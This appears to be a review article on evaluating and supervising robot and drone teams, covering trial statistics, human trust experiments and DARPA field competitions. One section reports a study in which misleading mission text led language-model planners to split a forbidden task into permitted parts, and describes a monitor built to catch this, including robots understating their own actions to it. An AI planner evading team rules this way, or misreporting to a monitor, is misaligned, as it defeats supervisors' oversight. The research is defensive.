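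Testers can use fewer trials by *pairing* them, that is, by running both policies from the same starting position with the same objects. Suppose policy A succeeds from 17 of 20 starting positions and policy B from 11. If the trials were unpaired, equally good policies would differ by at least this much about 8% of the time, by Fisher's exact test. With paired trials, only the positions where one policy succeeds and the other fails matter. If there are six of these and A succeeds in all six, the chance of such a one-sided result between equally good policies is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%. Testers should randomize the order within each pair, because batteries run down and daylight changes, and whoever scores the trials should not know which policy is running.

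Testers also have to decide before an experiment starts when it will stop. If they check for a significant difference five times during the experiment and stop as soon as they find one, a nominal 5% risk of a false positive rises to about 14%. Requiring 1% significance at each of the five checks keeps the overall risk below 5%.

The competition results show how small samples can mislead. Under the 2024 rules, the evaluation repeated 60 flights submitted by Shrinah and colleagues' method, and 53 (88%) were still critical. For the next most precise tool, the figure was 19 out of 24 (79%). The intervals are 78–94% and 60–91%, so the tools may be equally precise. Under the 2025 rules, the figures were 58 and 40 out of 60, a gap that chance is unlikely to explain.

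### Language-model planners and the rules of a mission

Language models now also plan for whole teams, as in UAVGENT's forest search. Chen and colleagues list several designs in which the model does not control flight directly. In Swarm-GPT, a safety filter checks the model's plan, and in TACOS, the model divides up the task and a separately trained controller carries it out.

A filter on each drone can still miss violations of a rule that applies to the whole team. Suppose the supervisor allows at most two drones at a time in the rescue helicopter's approach area. A language model might order three to enter, and each order would be valid on its own.

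Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric*, built a monitor for such cases and tested it on a simulated surveillance mission with three aircraft and one ground vehicle. Misleading text in the mission data led the language-model planners to divide a forbidden task into four permitted parts. The monitor works in five steps:

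1. Each robot reports its actions as numbered records, and a coordinator adds the time.
2. A local monitor checks the robot's own limits.
3. A mission monitor combines the records from all the robots and checks the team's rules.
4. A gap in the numbers reveals a lost record, and a central clock that ticks once a second reveals a robot that has gone silent.
5. If the monitor finds no violation but some evidence is missing, it reports "unknown" instead of "no violation".

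The attack broke three team rules. Kekatos and colleagues compared their monitor with local monitors alone and with a central monitor that ignored missing evidence.

| Monitor | No faults | One record lost | One robot jammed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local monitors only | 0 of 3 found | 0 of 3 found | 0 of 3 found |
| Central, ignoring gaps | 3 found | 2 found, 1 falsely cleared | 1 found, 2 falsely cleared |
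| Central, tracking gaps | 3 found | 2 found, 1 unknown | 1 found, 2 unknown |

Tracking the gaps changed three false all-clears to reports that the status was unknown, though it found no additional violations. A supervisor can act on an unknown status by holding the team back or sending another robot to look.

As with a heartbeat, a shorter time limit on a robot's silence causes more false alarms, while a longer one delays detection. Over 300 simulated missions with irregular delays, a 2-second limit caused about 2.9 false alarms per mission. A 5-second limit reduced this to about 0.5, and jamming was detected after about 4 seconds. A 10-second limit caused no false alarms, but detection took about 9 seconds. For the helicopter area, even 4 seconds could be too long, since a drone at search speed flies 56 metres in that time.

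Kekatos and colleagues argue that a reported violation is always real, because losing records can only remove evidence of one. This is right for a simple count or sum, but two of their three main rules include an exception for actions that command has authorised. If the record of an authorisation is lost, the monitor may report a permitted action as a violation. To be safe, it should report "unknown" whenever a permission could be among the missing records.

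The monitor also relies on robots to report their own actions truthfully. In another test, robots understated their radio emissions, and an independent sensor detected the discrepancy.

Kekatos and colleagues describe their results as controlled tests of the design, not measurements of accuracy in operation. Their perfect scores follow largely from the rules they built in. For instance, the monitor never cleared a real violation in 500 randomised missions with a lost record, but every loss was of a type it could detect.

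### From the simulator to the hillside

The size of the gap between simulation and reality depends on what the simulator has to imitate. Chen and colleagues call the gap severe for language-guided drones.

One of the largest measured gaps, found in the outdoor collision study, is in radio communication. When Kekatos and colleagues ran their monitor with real messaging software, the median delay was 3.7 milliseconds, or 42 milliseconds when they deliberately dropped 10% of the messages. The average delays in the outdoor study were 7 to 14 times longer than 42 milliseconds. An alarm triggered by 5 seconds of silence from a robot might therefore go off falsely much more often on a hillside than in the tests.

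Search performance can carry over much better, as in the Učka trials, where detections came close to the model's prediction. The person detectors carried over badly, mistaking rocks for people outdoors. Sinha and colleagues add that laboratory tests of unfamiliar conditions often use crude changes, such as turning day to night or replacing cups with bowls, that look little like the failures of a mature system.

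Starting simulated tests from recorded flights can narrow the gap between simulation and reality. *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety* (2025) describes Surrealist, a tool that reproduces a recorded flight in simulation and then generates harder versions of it. If the reproduced flight differs from the recording, engineers can correct the simulator before relying on the variants.

Measuring the gap between simulated and real success rates takes many flights. Suppose a simulator predicts that the hillside team will succeed in 90% of searches, and the team then succeeds in 16 out of 20 real ones. The 95% interval for the real rate runs from 58% to 92%, so the prediction could be almost right or more than 30 percentage points too high. Estimating the real rate to within 5 percentage points would take about 140 independent searches.

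A logic flaw found in simulation needs far less confirmation than a simulated success rate. If an auction waits forever for a crashed drone in simulation, the same software will do so in a real search, even if the simulator models the wind badly. The rescue service can repair the auction after one simulated failure, but it needs real searches before it can promise a 90% success rate.

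## How people trust and supervise robot teams in experiments

The walker's chances would still depend on what the supervisor does with the drones' reports, even if the rescue service knew exactly how often its drones succeed. The supervisor could believe a false "clear" and leave the walker on the hill, or doubt every true "clear" and send volunteers over ground that the drones have already searched well.

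*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that many later experiments build on, defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" in an uncertain situation where the person is vulnerable. *Reliance* is what the person does, which is to leave some of the work to the machine. Trust influences reliance but does not fully determine it. An operator may trust an automatic system and still leave it off because there is no time to engage it, or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Trust affects a mission only through the supervisor's reliance, yet researchers usually measure trust, and usually with questionnaires.

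### Too much trust and too little

*Over-trust* means trusting a system more than its abilities justify, and *under-trust*, which Lee and See call distrust, means trusting it less than they justify. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty over-trusted a faulty navigation system and did not step in as the ship drifted off course and ran aground. Operators in some paper mills under-trusted automated controllers and rejected them, even though the controllers could have helped them.

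On the hillside, a supervisor over-trusts the drones by accepting "clear" from under the pines, where the detector works badly, and under-trusts them by having people walk the open pasture again. The right amount of trust can be surprisingly small. Suppose the walker is equally likely to be in any of eight strips. A drone with a 40% chance of detecting a person flies over one strip and finds nobody. The probability that the walker is in that strip falls from 12.5% to

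0.125 × 0.6 / (1 − 0.125 × 0.4) = 7.9%.

A supervisor who crosses the strip off the map after one pass trusts the drone too much, even though it works perfectly. If fog on drone three's lens hides everything, its "clear" report should not change the 12.5%.

Trust can also match a team's average reliability but be wrong about particular robots or times. Lee and See use *functional specificity* for how much a person's trust distinguishes one component from another, and *temporal specificity* for how closely it follows changes from moment to moment. A supervisor who trusts every drone equally will overlook an unreliable one, and a supervisor who formed an opinion at noon may not notice that the detector gets worse at dusk.

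### Following a robot that had lost its way

The best-known experiment on over-trust used a fire alarm. The engineer Paul Robinette and four co-authors recruited 42 volunteers, mostly college students, and asked them to follow a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room. According to *In emergencies, should you trust a robot?* (2016), Georgia Tech's account of the study, a hidden researcher controlled the robot. For some volunteers, it entered the wrong room and circled twice before finding the right one. For several, it stopped moving, and an experimenter told them it had broken down.

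While the volunteers were in a room with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off the alarm. The volunteers opened the door and saw the robot, lit up in red, pointing to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had entered through. Robinette reported that all of them followed its directions, even if it had guided them badly before. People questioned the robot only when it made obvious errors during the emergency, and even then some went towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

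The researchers suspected that the robot had become an authority figure. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists other explanations from their paper: the volunteers may have known they were safe, may have been unusually trusting of technology because they were young students, or may have followed the robot out of politeness or because they thought the experiment required it. If they followed out of politeness, the experiment measured politeness more than trust. Because everyone followed the robot, the results cannot show whether its earlier mistakes had lowered trust a little or not at all.

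Other evacuation studies had very different results. According to *The Development of Overtrust*, people in the same researchers' earlier virtual tests did not follow a faulty robot. The paper suggests that real danger may lead people to shift responsibility onto the machine. In the simulations of *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023), most people did not follow the robot but instead followed a crowd running to another exit. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021) cites another group's test in which only about 12% of evacuees followed a physical robot.

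Wagner, who co-wrote the 2016 study, argues that researchers cannot assume laboratory results will hold in a real emergency, and that simulations need support from experiments with real robots. The spread of results, from 12% of participants to all of them, supports his view. It also suggests that behaviour in the smoke-filled hallway is a poor guide to behaviour on the hillside, where the supervisor looks at a screen, as in the virtual tests, but a real person's life is at stake.

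### One bad unit among good ones

A supervisor who discovers the fog on drone three must also decide how much to trust the other seven drones. *Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez et al., 2022) describes two strategies. With *component-specific trust*, a person loses confidence only in the part that failed, while with *system-wide trust*, they also lose some confidence in the rest.

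Keller and Rice, in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, tested which strategy people use. Their 36 participants did a tracking task that simulated flying a drone while monitoring two gauges, each with an automated aid for detecting faults. The aids were 100%, 85% or 75% reliable. An unreliable aid reduced people's trust in a reliable one beside it.

With two gauges, one bad aid is half the system, so later experiments added more gauges. *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016) summarises these experiments. Distrust still spread with four gauges, and with eight when only one aid was unreliable (70% reliable). False alarms spread distrust more than missed faults did, which matters for drones whose detectors mistake rocks for people.

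Rice and colleagues asked 94 people online to imagine a flight on which the oxygen masks dropped by mistake, and 120 others to imagine a rental car with a faulty fuel warning. People who read about the fault reported less trust across five devices, including unrelated ones such as the landing gear or the brakes. But the comparison averages all five devices, so the faulty one accounts for part of the loss. The loss also differed significantly between devices, so people did distinguish among them to some extent. Of a dozen or so personal traits, only how negatively people said they felt when automated devices fail predicted who lost the most trust, and that is close to restating the result.

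Spreading distrust is sometimes justified, however. The gauges' aids were designed to differ in reliability, but the eight drones share their software. Suppose the supervisor thinks there is a 10% chance that the latest update is flawed. With a flawed update, drones mistake a rock for a person in half of all strips, and with a sound one in 5%. After one such mistake, the probability that the update is flawed rises to 53%, and the expected error rate of the other seven drones rises from 9.5% to 29%. The supervisor should then trust all of them less. A fogged lens on one drone would not justify trusting the others less, so the right response depends on the cause of the fault, which is missing from a bare report that "drone three has failed".

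Walliser, de Visser and Shaw (2016), in *Application of a System-Wide Trust Strategy when Supervising Multiple Autonomous Agents*, found evidence that distrust also spreads when people supervise several drones. Experience may limit this spread. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* reports that experienced fighter pilots could tell reliable drones from unreliable ones. Most participants in the gauge experiments and surveys had no such training.

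### Judging a swarm as a whole

A supervisor can check eight drones individually, but not hundreds. In *Exploring the Effects of Swarm Degradations on Trustworthiness Perceptions, Reliance Intentions* (Hamdan, Capiola and colleagues, 2021), 23 people supervised a simulated swarm of 256 robots searching for targets. Each operator did six three-minute trials. One minute into each trial, between 5% and 50% of the robots degraded, after which the operator could change the swarm's heading once. Operators earned ten cents for every target found.

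After each trial, the operators rated from 1 to 5 how trustworthy the swarm was and how willing they were to rely on it. Hamdan and colleagues measured actual reliance by timing how long each operator waited before changing the heading.

| Robots degraded | Trustworthiness | Willingness to rely | Wait before intervening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.67 | 3.60 | 33 s |
| 10% | 3.36 | 3.39 | 19 s |
| 15% | 3.27 | 3.13 | 25 s |
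| 20% | 3.41 | 3.37 | 26 s |
| 25% | 3.12 | 3.05 | 29 s |
| 50% | 3.09 | 3.22 | 14 s |

The ratings drifted downwards, but none of the changes was statistically significant. The ratings also had almost no relation to people's behaviour. Their correlation with waiting time was −0.01 for trustworthiness and −0.10 for willingness to rely.

This apparently strong evidence against questionnaires may instead reflect a flaw in using response time to measure trust. An operator who turns the swarm at once may distrust it, or may have noticed unsearched ground on the left. The sample was also too small, as Hamdan and colleagues acknowledge, because the pandemic stopped the experiment early. In any one trial with 23 people, a measured correlation near zero is compatible with a true one of about 0.4 in either direction.

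*The Effect of Asset Degradation on Trust in Swarms* (Capiola, Hamdan and colleagues, 2024), a later online study, did find that, as expected, people were less willing to rely on swarms with more degraded robots, even when the swarms found the same number of targets. Capiola and colleagues interpret this as system-wide trust, and recommend displaying a swarm's performance and health so that people don't abandon one that still works.

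Some of that caution may be justified, because a damaged team has fewer robots to spare. If the hillside search needs six drones and two of the eight are lost, the remaining six can still cover the ground, but losing one more would leave too few. A supervisor who looked only at current coverage would not notice that the team had no spare drones left.

The controls affect performance as well as trust. In *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026), participants had to herd 25 simulated agents into a pen. They got an average of 20 in by guiding a robot helper that worked rather like a sheepdog, but only 10 by teleoperation. This difference was very unlikely to be due to chance. It suggests that some of the difficulty in supervising swarms comes from the interface and would not be fixed by making people trust the swarm more.

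### A model of how trust rises and falls

A questionnaire at the end of an experiment gives one value for something that has been changing throughout. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, built a model that updates predicted trust after every task. It keeps two running totals, α for good experiences and β for bad ones, and predicts

trust = α / (α + β).

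A success adds *w*ₛ to α, and a failure adds *w*_f to β. The weights and the starting values of α and β differ from person to person. For most participants, a failure carried more weight than a success (*w*_f > *w*ₛ).

A supervisor might start with α = 60 and β = 40, with a weight of 20 for a success and 50 for a failure, the weights Guo and Yang use in an illustration.

| Event | α | β | Trust |
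|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | 40 | 0.60 |
| Success | 80 | 40 | 0.67 |
| Success | 100 | 40 | 0.71 |
| Failure | 100 | 90 | 0.53 |
| Success | 120 | 90 | 0.57 |
| Success | 140 | 90 | 0.61 |

One failure costs more than two successes had gained. To regain the old level after a failure takes

(*w*_f × α) / (*w*ₛ × β)

successes, with α and β taken just before the failure. Here that is 6.25, so the drones need seven good results in a row. The formula also implies that a supervisor who trusted them more to begin with would take longer to come round.

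Over many tasks, trust settles at *rw*ₛ / (*rw*ₛ + (1 − *r*)*w*_f), where *r* is the robot's reliability. For a team that succeeds 90% of the time, this supervisor's trust settles at 0.78. If the trust scale can be read as a probability, which is debatable, anyone who weights failures more heavily than successes will always under-trust a team of constant reliability.

Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people who had supervised four simulated drones. Each person steered the drones with a joystick while checking their images for threats with help from an imperfect detector, and reported their trust after each of 100 trials. Guo and Yang gave the model the first ten reports and then every tenth one. Its typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two older models, which they had to adapt to the same data. They did not compare it with simply repeating the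 person's last report, which might also do well because most people's trust soon levelled off.

The model did not fit every participant. Guo and Yang sorted people into three types: "Bayesian decision makers", whose trust followed the model, "oscillators", whose trust swung widely, and "disbelievers", whose trust stayed low throughout. One of the two measures used for sorting was the model's own error, so the first group fits the model partly by construction. The disbelievers matter more in practice, because even a long run of good searches would not raise their trust.

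The model assumes that a robot's ability never changes, which is its main weakness on a hillside. After 100 tasks at 90% success, the supervisor in the example has a trust of 0.775, and one more failure lowers it by less than 0.02. If the lens then fogs over completely, ten failures in a row lower trust only to 0.64. Real supervisors may react faster, but a long good record could well slow them down.

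Supervisors also hear about robots from other people. *TIP* (Guo, Yang and Shi, 2023) extended the approach to include reported experience as well as direct experience. In a test with 15 pairs of people, the extended model predicted trust better than a baseline model. A rescue service that changes supervisors halfway through a search would need a model like this, because the second supervisor starts with the first one's opinion.

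### Winning trust back

Robots can regain trust after a failure by succeeding at later attempts. Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, showed people online videos of a robot picking up and placing objects. The first video showed a success, one of five kinds of failure, or a failure followed by a success, and two more successes came afterwards. After each video, participants bet money on either the robot's next attempt or a coin toss. Successful attempts restored the robot's perceived reliability after a failure, with no apology or explanation.

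A bet is better evidence of reliance than a rating, because people lose money if they misjudge. But when the alternative is a coin toss, anyone who thinks the robot will succeed more than half the time should bet on it. The bet therefore can't show whether they expect a success rate of 90% or 99%, a difference that matters to a rescue service.

The recovery of trust also depends on people seeing the robot succeed. Violette's participants watched the object land in the right place, and Guo and Yang's model likewise requires immediate feedback on whether each task went well. A supervisor who receives a "clear" report seldom finds out whether it was true, so trust could stay the same whether drone three sends 50 false reports or an honest drone sends 50 true ones. Practice searches with hidden markers, like those on Učka mountain, would give supervisors feedback on whether such reports are true.

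In *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2016) had a robot in a simulated office evacuation apologise for a mistake, promise to do better or give further reasons to trust it. They concluded that the timing of these attempts is crucial. But a promise to do better should not change how much people rely on a robot unless something about the robot has changed. If a search drone apologises while its lens is still fogged and its operator trusts it again, the search gets worse.

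*When Robots Say No* (2025) studies how trust recovers when a robot declines a request and explains why. It argues that a refusal may put trust at greater risk than a mistake, because the robot seems to take responsibility for the effect on the team. A drone makes this kind of refusal when it records a strip as "not searched" because its images look strange. An explanation such as "lens obscured since 14:10" would show the supervisor which strips to search again without affecting confidence in the other drones.

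Losing communication can also damage trust. *Swift Trust in Mobile Ad Hoc Human-Robot Teams* (2024) describes an experiment in which 22 people, two of them emergency professionals, worked with two robots, and some teams had a communications outage. *Co-Movement and Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2024) appears to report ratings from the same experiment. After the mission, trust averaged 81.1% with full communications and 60.5% with the outage. The outage group had started at 73.3%, and its drop was not statistically significant, so the outage may mainly have kept trust from growing rather than reduced it. Supervisors outdoors will see many outages, but can learn little from them about how well a drone searches.

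*Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) proposes replacing the goal of trust repair with "satisficing", which means keeping trust at a level sufficient for the task. This avoids treating every drop in trust as damage, but someone still has to work out what level is sufficient, which for drone three's reports is zero.

### Alerts and confidence displays

Alerts save the supervisor from watching eight screens, but most of them will be false if the target is rare. Suppose the detector raises a false alarm over 1% of the hillside's 1,670 squares and has a 40% chance of detecting the walker. One sweep then produces about 17 false alarms and, on average, 0.4 correct alerts, so each alert has roughly a 2% chance of being the walker. The alerts arrive about every 28 seconds. A supervisor who learns to dismiss them will be right nearly every time but may miss the walker.

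Raising the detector's threshold makes each alert more likely to be real, but each sweep more likely to miss the walker. If it cuts false alarms by 90% and lowers the chance of detection to 30%, an alert has about a 15% chance of being real. With fewer alerts, the supervisor can spend more time on each image. The better setting depends on how many sweeps the batteries allow and how well a hurried person judges a photograph.

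An alert about one problem takes attention away from others. In the trial by Barr and colleagues, this led operators to miss other messages. Designers therefore need to rank alerts across the whole team, which eight separate alarm systems cannot do.

Showing the detector's confidence in each alert would let the supervisor sort the alerts, provided the percentages are accurate, so that about 80% of the alerts marked "80%" turn out to be people. A detector trained on benchmark images may not be this accurate outdoors, and a precise but wrong percentage could encourage more over-trust than no percentage. Confidence scores also don't help with the fogged lens, which produces no alerts. For that, the supervisor needs a map of where the team has searched, how well and with which drone, including the "unknown" status that Kekatos and colleagues built into their monitor.

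### Small samples, low stakes and questionnaires

Most of these experiments are small, and the participants had little to lose. Operators in *Warmth and Competence in the Swarm* (2026), a study of how 16 people perceived the robot teams they worked with, earned 50 pence for each successful round. Small samples can still reveal large effects, such as the doubled score with the robot helper. They are much worse at showing that an effect is absent, so the null results of Hamdan and colleagues are only weak evidence of no effect.

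Low stakes are a more serious problem, because raising them can reverse a result. For example, people ignored a faulty robot on a screen but followed one through smoke. Lee and See also cite evidence that pilots trust and rely on automation more than students do, so studies that use students may overestimate trust and reliance in some tasks and underestimate them in others.

One example in Lee and See's review casts particular doubt on questionnaires. People who score high on a questionnaire about complacency towards automation should miss more automation failures. In one experiment, however, high scorers detected 53.4% of the failures and low scorers only 18.7%. Rice and colleagues reply that researchers first found system-wide trust in people's behaviour, not in their answers. This is a fair defence of the gauge experiments, but not of Rice and colleagues' own surveys about imaginary flights.

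A more direct test for the rescue service would be to have trained supervisors run a practice search in which one drone's camera fogs over. Researchers would record whether each supervisor had that strip searched again, and how many properly searched strips they sent people back to. Missing the fogged strip would indicate over-trust, and repeating good searches would indicate under-trust, so researchers would not need to ask supervisors how they feel. If a new display raised the share of supervisors who caught the fault from 50% to 80%, a study with about 39 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Each supervisor could take part only once, because anyone who has missed a fogged lens will look for it the next time.

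## What field trials and competitions showed

In a field trial, real robots work outside the laboratory on something close to their intended task, for example a practice search with a fogged camera. The team faces problems that no tester planned, such as a radio link that fails behind a wall. The survey by Phillips and colleagues showed that field trials are rare for larger teams.

Even in a field trial, the organisers choose the site, date, tasks and safety staff, and each choice leaves some conditions untested. In November 2021, rain stopped a day of outdoor tests at a US Army training site, so the researchers worked with simulated robots in a hotel conference room instead. Their results therefore contain no evidence about how the robots perform in rain. Similarly, when a safety pilot lands a straying drone to protect people, nobody learns whether the drone would have recovered by itself.

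### The Subterranean Challenge

DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, ran the Subterranean Challenge, a three-year, $82 million competition for teams of robots that explore underground. Rounds in tunnels and urban structures took place in 2019 and 2020. When COVID-19 cancelled the cave round, one team, CSIRO Data61, organised its own round in natural caves in Queensland, according to *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022). The final, in September 2021, combined all three settings in a cavern in Louisville, Kentucky.

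Tranzatto, Dharmadhikari and colleagues (2022), in *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge*, describe the rules of the scored run:

- Each team had 60 minutes to find 40 objects, including backpacks, phones and mannequins that represented survivors.
- A report earned a point if it named the right kind of object and gave its position to within 5 metres.
- A team could submit only 45 reports, which discouraged guessing.
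- Only one person could command the robots. Four others could help to prepare them in the half hour before the start.

DARPA rearranged the course before the scored run without telling the teams. It also added surprises, such as an opening that closed after a robot had stepped through.

| Team | Points out of 40 |
|---|---|
| CERBERUS | 23 (won the tie-break) |
| CSIRO Data61 | 23 |
| MARBLE | 18 |
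| Explorer | 17 |
| CoSTAR | 13 |
| CTU-CRAS-NORLAB | 7 |
| Coordinated Robotics | 2 |
| Robotika | 2 |

The two best teams, CERBERUS and CSIRO Data61, each scored 23 points and missed 17 of the 40 objects. CERBERUS won because it scored its last point earlier, by less than a minute or so. Each team had only one scored run, and CERBERUS had come third over two shorter runs earlier that week. Even if every object were an independent trial, chance could easily explain the gap between 23 points and 18, though not the gap between 23 and 7.

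### What went wrong underground

The winners published detailed figures for their four walking robots:

| Robot | Time on the course | Share of that time in operation | Distance | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANYmal 1 | 57 min | 31% | 240 m | 8 |
| ANYmal 2 | 60 min | 69% | 687 m | 8 |
| ANYmal 3 | 47 min | 34% | 311 m | 1 |
| ANYmal 4 | 50 min | 58% | 500 m | 6 |

Together, the robots operated for about half of their time on the course. A robot that stood still for any reason counted as not operating, so the other half was not all breakdowns. The robots did not share their findings, and two that crossed the same section could report the same object twice.

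Some of the failures were mechanical. In the first preliminary run, a robot caught its foot in a railway track and shut down because its motors drew too much current as it tried to keep walking. Others came from software. In the scored run, the team's drone flew up into the space above the starting area instead of entering the cave, because the operators had no way to mark that space as off limits. The safety pilot landed it, and the team scored all its points with walking robots.

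Localisation also failed. CERBERUS had software that combined the robots' camera images into a shared map, but the walls at the entrance to the urban section had too little texture for it to match images reliably. Most of its matches there were wrong, which skewed the map. The supervisor then relied mainly on each robot's own estimate of its position.

A badly chosen alarm threshold may have hurt the team more than any of these faults. CERBERUS had set its gas alarm at 1,500 parts per million of carbon dioxide, half of DARPA's official level, hoping to detect leaks from further away. One robot then sent 30 gas reports in five minutes. The supervisor had to work through them while directing the other robots, and the team scored nothing for the next 18 minutes, almost a third of the run.

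Team CoSTAR took eight robots to the final. *An Addendum to NeBula* (2025) attributes the team's poor scored run partly to unexpected device failures in the robots' locomotion systems, which were separate from the team's autonomy equipment. Pandemic restrictions had also kept the team away from its laboratory and robots, so it had done too little hardware integration. The paper takes its detailed performance figures from the second preliminary run, so they are a poor guide to how often the whole system would work in a scored run.

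### Relays, time limits and fallback plans

Radio signals travel badly through rock. CERBERUS parked a wheeled robot with a directional antenna where the course's three sections met, and its walking robots could drop small radio relays as they advanced. Since the relays could not cover the whole course, the supervisor also let robots explore out of contact for a set time, between 5 and 13 minutes in the scored run. They then had to turn back, so a trip could last up to twice the set time.

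In the second preliminary run, the team forbade its robots to leave radio range. They explored less new ground, but the score fell only from 7 to 6. DARPA had changed the course between runs, so the comparison is little help in judging how many points the solo trips were worth. Tranzatto and colleagues believe that short trips worked better than long ones because the supervisor received findings early and could redirect the robots. Short trips also limit how much information the team loses if a robot never returns. The hillside drones could likewise keep their trips behind the ridge short.

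Team Explorer relied more on drones. *Resilient Multi-Sensor Exploration of Multifarious Environments with a Team of Aerial Robots* (Best, Garg and colleagues, 2022) reports that three drones flew in the scored run, one of which took off from the back of a ground robot. An operator guided the other two towards the urban section, where they explored autonomously. The drones found all eight objects in their area, earned about a third of the team's 17 points and landed safely.

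These drones had more than one failsafe. Their software used a *behaviour tree*, which repeatedly checks a ranked set of conditions and carries out the action for the first one that applies. In simplified form, the order was:

1. If a critical sensor has failed, land.
2. If the battery is low, fly home, or land somewhere safe if home is out of reach.
3. If the drone is stuck, retrace its path.
4. Otherwise, explore places that no teammate has seen.

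In tests at an abandoned hospital, a drone with a low battery found that a door had closed across its route home. It deleted that route, worked out another and landed safely. In a natural cave, a drone underestimated how long it would take to fly back up a steep flight of stairs. With its battery almost empty, it turned round and landed at the bottom. Drones searching downhill from their launch point could make the same mistake.

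Best and colleagues used the same software in eight environments without adjusting it, which is good evidence that it was not tuned to one site. However, they selected the flights to show varied situations and interesting recoveries, so the results do not give a failure rate.

CERBERUS prepared for the final with 86 days of field tests at 15 sites in four countries. Before the scored run, the team rejected last-minute software changes that might have fixed known problems, and it considers that caution crucial to its win.

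After the final, Tranzatto and colleagues replayed their recordings and compared the position estimates with DARPA's exact map of the course. During the run, the software had thinned its laser measurements to one point every 20 centimetres in case the computers could not keep up. A spacing of 10 centimetres improved the position estimates, but a replay cannot show how many more objects the team would have found.

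In later field work, the drones in *SwarmNxt* lost almost no radio messages, while those tested by Phillips and colleagues lost many. The radios and sites differed too much for these results to show a trend.

### One commander and a hundred robots

DARPA's OFFSET programme tested much larger teams of cheap drones and ground robots at military training sites built to look like towns. The last exercise took place in November 2021 at Fort Campbell, on a site about 300 metres across with around 45 buildings. Printed markers represented people, bombs and clues. Some markers could "neutralise" a robot by Bluetooth, and the robot then had to abandon its task until a simulated medic revived it.

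The roboticist Julie Adams told IEEE Spectrum that earlier research had found that a supervisor's workload rose with the number of ground robots and that performance often suffered. Adams worked with an OFFSET team led by Raytheon BBN, whose system was meant to make workload rise less as robots were added. The commander wore a virtual-reality headset and gave orders such as "survey this building", and software chose suitable robots nearby. Using a plan written in advance, the commander could launch dozens of robots with a single command.

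Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, measured the workload of the team's two commanders in four steps:

1. A chest strap recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, a microphone recorded speech, and a meter measured the noise in the room.
2. Neural networks turned these readings into estimates of mental, physical, auditory and speech workload.
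3. An eye tracker would not fit with the headset, so a fixed average from a model of an easier supervision task stood in for visual workload.
4. The software combined the estimates every five seconds into a score, on which 60 or more out of 100 counted as overload.

The commanders were overloaded in 377 of 12,181 estimates, or 3.1%. The paper gives 3.2%, apparently because it divided by the 11,804 normal estimates instead of the total. The average hides large differences between sessions:

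| Period | Estimates in overload |
|---|---|
| All 12 recorded sessions | 3.1% |
| 16 November, first 35 minutes, with official visitors watching | 16.2% |
| 16 November, after most visitors had left | 4.7% |
| 17 November, with network failures and high wind | 6.1% |

The longest continuous period of overload lasted 4 minutes and 15 seconds on 17 November, while the network was failing and the team was restarting its software with simulated robots. Faults can therefore overload a commander even when few real robots are moving. Both commanders also said their work became much harder when they could not rely on the software to choose robots and had to pick them one by one.

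The 3.1% is a rough figure. Both commanders had helped to build the system, so a newly trained supervisor might struggle more. Visual workload was given a fixed value that could not rise at busy moments, which may have hidden some overload. Stress probably had the opposite effect, because it raised the commanders' heart rates and made their physical workload look too high. The noise meter kept failing, and randomly drawn values replaced its missing readings.

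A commander with a normal workload can also lose track of where the robots are. One recalled giving orders while the displayed positions were at least half a minute old, and said, "We were flying blind." A drone searching a hillside flies more than 400 metres in that time.

Adams and colleagues add that the robots could easily recognise the printed markers. Real people and objects would cause more recognition errors, which could increase the workload. The study also doesn't report how many markers the robots found or missed, so it provides much more evidence about the commanders' effort than about the quality of the search.

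### How many robots flew, and how many fell

Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* answers its own question with "Absolutely". The counts in the paper support a more modest claim:

| Session | Real robots available | Robots launched |
|---|---|---|
| 16 November | 91 | 74 real ones in the first 35 minutes, and 103 different robots after the team had added 30 simulated ones |
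| 17 November | 118 planned, 81 when the main launch finally took place | Two test drones in the first hour and a half, then a launch cut short by falling drones |
| 18 November, last session | 140 | 110 different robots, some of them simulated, under two commanders |

These counts include every robot used during a session, and fewer were active at any one time. They show that one trained person could direct dozens of real robots, and about a hundred when some were simulated, but not that one person could control a hundred real robots moving at once.

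The commander also had help from people who watched for danger in the field, changed batteries, ran the software that assigned the robots and revived neutralised drones. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes the exercise's other team, from Northrop Grumman, which had one commander but 13 or 14 people in all. That team brought 274 robots and had 181 in place for a joint session with Adams's team. Space was short, so the other 93 were not necessarily broken. According to *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023), DARPA limited the size of the launch area to make the teams solve the problem of launching so many robots.

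Most losses during the missions were simulated. On 16 November, the number of active robots fell steeply early on because the markers neutralised so many. That drop reflects the difficulty of DARPA's scenario, not how often the robots broke down.

The next day, gusts reached 28 miles an hour (12.5 metres a second), slightly more than the hillside drones' motors can handle. Almost as soon as the main launch began, drones of one older model, the 3DR Solo, started falling from the sky. The team's leading explanation is that the wind tilted them beyond a preset limit and their controllers stopped correcting. The commander's display was not receiving the drones' positions, so the first attempts to recall them came about six minutes after the launch.

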